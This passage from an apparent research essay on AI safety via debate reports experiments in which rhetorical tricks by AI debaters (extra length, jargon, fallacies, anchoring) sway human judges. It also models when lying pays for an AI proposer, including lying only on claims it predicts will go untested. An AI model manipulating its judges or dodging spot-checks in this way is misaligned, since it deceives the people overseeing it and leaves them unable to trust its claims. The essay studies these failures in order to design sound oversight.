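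Diversity may still help when jurors discuss a case. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member AI panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell slightly. The diverse panels differed in both their models and their assigned personalities, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Requiring the identical models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

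Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can deliberately exploit human weaknesses. In their study, 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, fallacies, or an attempt to anchor the reader to an early piece of information. Verdicts moved towards the side using the trick by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the culprit. The plausible range is about 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick.

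Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary attempt at persuasion might have less effect. However, a trained debater would also select tricks that worked and could adapt them to the judge. The tricks helped both sides, so they might partly cancel out if both used them, but the experiment did not test this.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the gap may come from an advantage to speaking first, or the two stories in which the honest side went first may have been easier.

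Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The judges who cited evidence may have been more careful readers to begin with, but the result fits the idea that a judge should look for something to check before deciding which side argues better.

### Outcomes that don't depend on the judge

Human science has often converged on truths that nobody could verify at the start, so its history may show what debate is missing. Peer review resembles debate because researchers succeed by convincing judges. The replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when others repeated the experiments, suggests that this can go badly wrong. Some researchers had learned to try one analysis after another until a result looked publishable. By contrast, persuasion cannot change the result of an experiment or whether a machine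 works. On this view, science converges largely because such results keep correcting what reviewers accept, while a debate that ends with the judge's verdict lacks that correction.

Testing claims against outcomes could raise the ceiling calculated above. Suppose a share t of claims eventually gets a decisive test, whether or not the critic could refute them. The share of false claims that escape both the critic and the test is then h(1 − t). If h is 0.6, testing half of the claims would raise the ceiling from 62.5% to about 77%.

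Outcomes could also change what a proposer gains from lying. If it earns 1 for every accepted claim and loses L when a test refutes one, a false claim that no critic can refute earns on average

$$1-tL$$

Lying has a negative expected payoff only if L, the penalty as a multiple of the reward, is greater than 1/t, where t is the fraction of claims tested. If one claim in twenty is tested, the penalty has to be more than twenty times the reward. The proposer must also be unable to predict which claims will be tested, or it can be honest about those and lie about the rest.

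But outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Mathematics makes progress with few experiments, although counting the faces of a picture frame or running a program that checks proofs plays a similar part. Philosophy has even fewer such checks. Much good research also comes from people who care about a problem and report their failures, though no reward makes them. Outcomes reward finding the truth but not sharing it, and companies often keep discoveries secret. A developer can't assume that an AI system shares a good scientist's motives.

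Some outcomes also arrive too late to help. People need to know before an AI system becomes much more capable whether it will stay safe afterward. Markets deal with a milder version of this problem by letting people profit from a good prediction before the result is known. A similar scheme could reward AI systems for forecasts, but some of those forecasts would eventually have to be checked against real outcomes.

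### Conditions for a true result

Each condition in the table comes from one of these arguments.

| Condition | Argument for it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer eventually tries a true version | The synthesis loop | Revision never ends, or stops at a false version |
| The critic can find a good objection to every false version | The survival calculation | Further rounds can't raise confidence above a ceiling |
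| The judge upholds good objections, even on questions the debaters have steered towards | Systematic judge errors | A false claim wins at the judge's blind spot |
| The judge rejects bad objections to true versions | Angluin's learner, which never loses the right rule | The exchange discards the truth and may not return to it |
| Agreed definitions or outside evidence decide between consistent rivals | Dialectical systems and abstract argumentation | The order of proposals or the choice of terms decides the result |
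| Training doesn't make false claims harder to refute | The rise of h in the survival calculation | More claims survive, but fewer of the survivors are true |

Synthesis can end in a correct program when its checker misses no errors and raises no false alarms, because such a checker can serve as both critic and judge. Without one, a developer could estimate h by planting claims that it knows to be false. If the critic refuted all of 100 planted claims, h for claims of that kind would probably be below 3%. This result would be weak evidence about h for subtler falsehoods, because a developer can plant only errors that somebody already understands.
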